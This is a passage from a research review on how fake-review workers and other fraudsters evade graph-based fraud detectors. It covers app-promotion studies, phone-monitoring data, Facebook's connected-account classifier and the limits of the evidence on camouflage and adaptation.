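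The accounts also support the assumption behind FRAUDAR that fraudsters reuse accounts, since accounts cost money. This reuse creates the dense blocks of reviewers and products that FRAUDAR looks for. For 12 of the 39 workers, every pair of accounts had reviewed at least one app in common, and one worker's accounts had an average of 79 apps in common. Adding harmless reviews of other apps would not remove these overlaps.

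A worker can avoid the overlaps by using each account only once, but then has to recover the account's whole cost from one sale. Two workers quoted $8 and $10 for reviews from accounts they would then abandon, while the average price of a review was $2.16. Simulated spammers gained much less from new accounts than from established ones, and these prices suggest that real fraudsters may also pay more for each review from a single-use account.

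By May 2019, Google had closed about 10% of the 1,164 accounts. Two workers had lost 65 of their 82 accounts, while the other 37 workers had lost about 5% of theirs. Rahman and colleagues could not tell which tactics explained the difference, because Google keeps its detector secret and the workers did not reveal all their accounts. Workers may also have chosen to share accounts that Google had not closed.

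The interviews have a similar weakness. Of the 560 workers the researchers contacted, 72 replied and 25 qualified. People who sell fake reviews have reasons to exaggerate their skill, and the workers' explanations of why Google removes some reviews are guesses about a system they cannot inspect. The records of the 39 other workers are better evidence of what fraudsters do, but they cover only the accounts those workers shared.

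### What workers' phones recorded

In *RacketStore*, Hernandez, Recabarren and colleagues (2021) later collected data that fraudsters find harder to manipulate. They paid app-promotion workers and ordinary users to install a monitoring app on their phones, 580 belonging to workers and 223 to ordinary users. Some people may have had several phones. The app recorded which accounts were on the phone and, every five seconds, which app was on the screen.

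Much of the workers' activity looked ordinary. The number of apps in daily use overlapped heavily with that of regular users, as did the permissions those apps requested. Other features were very different:

| Feature of the phone | Workers | Regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail accounts, median | 21 | 2 |
| Apps installed, average | 77.6 | 65.5 |
| Reviews posted from its accounts, average | 208.9 | 1.9 |
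| Days from installing an app to reviewing it, average | 10.4 | 85.1 |

The last comparison is the weakest, because the regular users had posted only 35 reviews for which the researchers could measure the delay.

Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier to identify workers' phones. In cross-validation on 178 workers' phones and 88 regular ones, it detected 93.8% of the workers' phones, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. Their other classifier labelled at least one app as being for personal use on 123 of the 178 workers' phones. Personal use of the same phone was therefore not enough to hide the paid work.

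The choice of features helps explain this. The most important was the total number of apps reviewed from the phone's accounts, which further activity can only raise. The share of apps that looked promoted was also important, but a worker could lower it by installing and using other apps. Another strong feature was the average number of reviews per account, which a worker could lower by adding unused accounts. A worker could also start again by buying a new phone.

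To look like regular users, workers would have to wait longer before each review, use the promoted apps more and post from fewer accounts. The researchers argue that this would reduce profits and expose workers to malicious apps for longer. The argument is plausible, but nobody tested the classifier against workers trying to evade it.

The detector may also be less accurate in practice. The study relied on workers from Facebook groups who agreed to be monitored, and on a small number of regular users. Even at the reported rates, if one phone in 1,000 belonged to a worker, the detector would flag about 15 honest owners for every worker it caught.

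The other classifier, which identifies promoted apps, had an F1 score of 99.7%, but its test was easy. The researchers labelled an app as promoted only if workers had advertised it and it was on at least five workers' phones and no regular user's phone. They labelled an app as regular only if it had at least 15,000 reviews and was on none of the workers' phones. These rules left out the difficult cases, such as popular apps that also buy reviews. About 90% of the examples were promoted, so calling every example promoted would have given an F1 score of about 95%.

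### Facebook's use of connected accounts

The workers' phones gave researchers evidence that Google Play's public pages do not contain. Facebook looked for similar evidence in its own social graph. In *Deep Entity Classification*, Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021) describe a system for finding abusive accounts that earlier systems missed. To judge an account, the system uses features of the accounts connected to it, on the grounds that these features are hard to manipulate.

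According to VentureBeat's *Facebook's DEC AI framework took down hundreds of millions of fake accounts* (2019), Facebook's traditional approach used features such as an account's age, number of friends and location. A fraudster can change many of these or wait for the account to age. Features of an account's friends are harder to change, because the friends have their own histories and have to accept the connection.

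Suppose a fake account has 20 friends, all with one-year-old accounts, and the detector uses the average age of those friends' accounts. To raise that average to five years, the fraudster would need 20 more friends with nine-year-old accounts. The fraudster would have to persuade 20 strangers, or buy or recruit old accounts, as the app-promotion workers did. The feature makes evasion harder, but anyone who can pay for enough old accounts can still raise the average.

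VentureBeat reported that Facebook credited the system with reducing abusive accounts by 20%, or "hundreds of millions" of accounts, in its first two years. This is the largest measured effect of a graph-based defence on real attackers in the studies described here. The reduction lasted while attackers were free to adapt, which suggests that they did not quickly find an easy way round the system.

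The figure describes the whole system, so it does not separate the value of features based on connected accounts from that of better training or more labels. It is also the company's own estimate, and nobody can directly count the abusive accounts that remain. Xu and colleagues estimate that these make up about 5% of monthly active users.

They also report that Facebook removed 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most within minutes of registration. An account that lasts only a few minutes has little time to build a history or make friends. Add-only attacks on a graph-based detector therefore matter mainly for the minority of accounts that get past the first checks.

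### Camouflage that researchers observed or assumed

*SCFCRC* (2025) uses a toy example to illustrate two kinds of camouflage. In feature camouflage, fraudsters imitate honest users' behaviour, for example in the reviews they post. In relation camouflage, they connect to honest users through one kind of link but mainly to other fraudsters through another.

The idea was already central to *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Its detector, CARE-GNN, is one of those that later missed many more fakes when MonTi added nodes. CARE-GNN selects neighbours by similarity, which makes sense if fraudsters have many honest neighbours, but such neighbours do not prove that the fraudsters were hiding.

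The Yelp graph used in the MonTi experiments links reviews that give the same product the same rating. A fake five-star review of a popular restaurant is therefore linked to genuine five-star reviews as soon as it appears, though the reviewer may have only wanted to praise the restaurant. In a payment graph, fraudsters are likewise linked to their victims as a by-product of the fraud, because they need the victims' money.

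Researchers can observe the links and measure how similar the linked accounts are. They need further evidence to conclude that the fraudster chose the links as a disguise, and still more to conclude that the fraudster was responding to a particular detector. The organiser who recruited real reviewers for their authenticity and a worker who checks train times on the same phone can both make fraud harder to detect, but only the organiser's choice is evidence of intent.

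Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safeguarding Fraud Detection from Attacks* that financial fraudsters imitate normal accounts and alter the graph to mislead detectors. They cite earlier literature on criminals changing their methods and a 2022 survey by the accounting firm PwC. In that survey, 46% of organisations reported fraud or other economic crime within two years, and organised crime groups appeared to be becoming more professional. Neither survey finding measures how fraudsters' features or links change after a bank installs a GNN.

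Wu and colleagues therefore simulated the behaviour by changing some features of selected fraud nodes and linking those nodes to innocent ones, in a medical insurance dataset and an Amazon dataset. An add-only attacker could create some of these links but change existing features only through new activity.

Their defence learns a cleaned version of the graph. One part of its training penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{class} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(y_i - y_j)^2,$$

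where $A_{ij}$ is the learned weight of the link between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $y$ is 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate. Only links between a fraud node and a legitimate one add to the penalty, so training tends to weaken them. This is useful if fraudsters created those links as a disguise, but like pruning, it may also discard links between fraudsters and their victims.

"Camouflage" can also cover opposite behaviours. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe fake accounts that form dense clusters to strengthen one another, and others that refuse connections with other fakes or befriend as many real users as possible. If researchers count all of these as evasion, almost any position in a graph can look like an adaptation. A comparison of fraudsters' behaviour before and after a detector changes, like the one at Spar Nord, would be better evidence of adaptation, if the fraudsters could notice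 the change.

### Fraud missing from the records

The most successful evasion is the least likely to appear in a dataset. Suppose a platform has 1,000 fake accounts and catches 600. If 10% of the caught accounts and 60% of the 400 missed accounts have a manufactured history, the true share is 30%, but a researcher who studies only the caught accounts will report 10%.

Labels that come from a detector make the problem worse. In the Yelp data used to test PETGEN, the reviewers labelled as fraudulent were those Yelp's own software had flagged. A model trained on such labels learns partly to reproduce Yelp's decisions, and a fake reviewer who fooled Yelp counts as honest. An attack that makes another fraudster resemble this reviewer might then seem to disguise the fraudster as an honest user. Datasets that label bots by other means can include some that a detector misses, such as those BoCloak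 copied, but their labels also contain errors.

Graphs can also have gaps. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan explain that researchers often label accounts scattered across a network and collect only part of the structure around them. The missing part may include a fraudster's helpers and their links.

The field studies reduce these problems in different ways. The smurfing test needs no fraud labels because it looks for a distortion in the payments as a whole. The app-promotion studies recruited fraudsters directly, so they could include accounts that Google had not caught. At the time of the phone study, Google Play still displayed 217,041 reviews from accounts on the workers' phones. This number does not give a rate of evasion, because some of those reviews were probably genuine and the researchers could not count the reviews Google had already removed.

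### Trial and error, and the cost of generated text

Fraudsters can learn from what a platform removes. All 18 workers in the interview study knew that Google had deleted some of their reviews. They compared deleted reviews with surviving ones and formed theories about why Google had deleted them. One said he chose accounts by how well their earlier reviews had survived. The FRAUD-RLA program learned in a similar way from accepted and rejected card payments, but it had far more trials than the workers did.

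Rahman and colleagues propose a defence that interferes with this feedback. After removing a fake review, the store would continue to show it to the account that posted it, to other accounts it suspects of having the same owner, and to the app's developer. Workers would then have to keep separate accounts to check what the public sees. The researchers did not test the idea, and it would hide the removal from honest reviewers whom the store had wrongly flagged.

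Generative AI could make some additions cheaper. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan say that it can produce realistic profile pictures, biographies and posts, but they do not measure how much this saves. It may save little on app reviews, because the most repeated reviews in the 2019 study included "good" and "nice", and developers often supplied the text. Workers were limited more by accounts and devices, and generated text does not give an account a history or persuade a real user to accept a friend request. Generative AI could be more useful for fake accounts that have to hold conversations or post regularly for months.

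The field studies support several of the laboratory findings. Fraudsters do fabricate account histories and recruit accounts that have real ones, and counts and dense overlaps remain useful for detection because added activity does not remove them. The field studies do not confirm the attacks that use a detector's gradient to choose each addition. Neither app-promotion study describes a worker who trained a surrogate model or calculated a gradient, and the smurfing test looked only for knowledge of a single threshold. Heijmans and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may lack the knowledge and control that their white-box attacker has.

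These studies were not designed to find such attacks, and the attacks would be hard to recognise. An investigator can see which payments or reviews a fraudster added, but the fraudster could have arrived at them by calculating a gradient, by trial and error or by luck. Telling which would probably require the fraudster's software or a confession.
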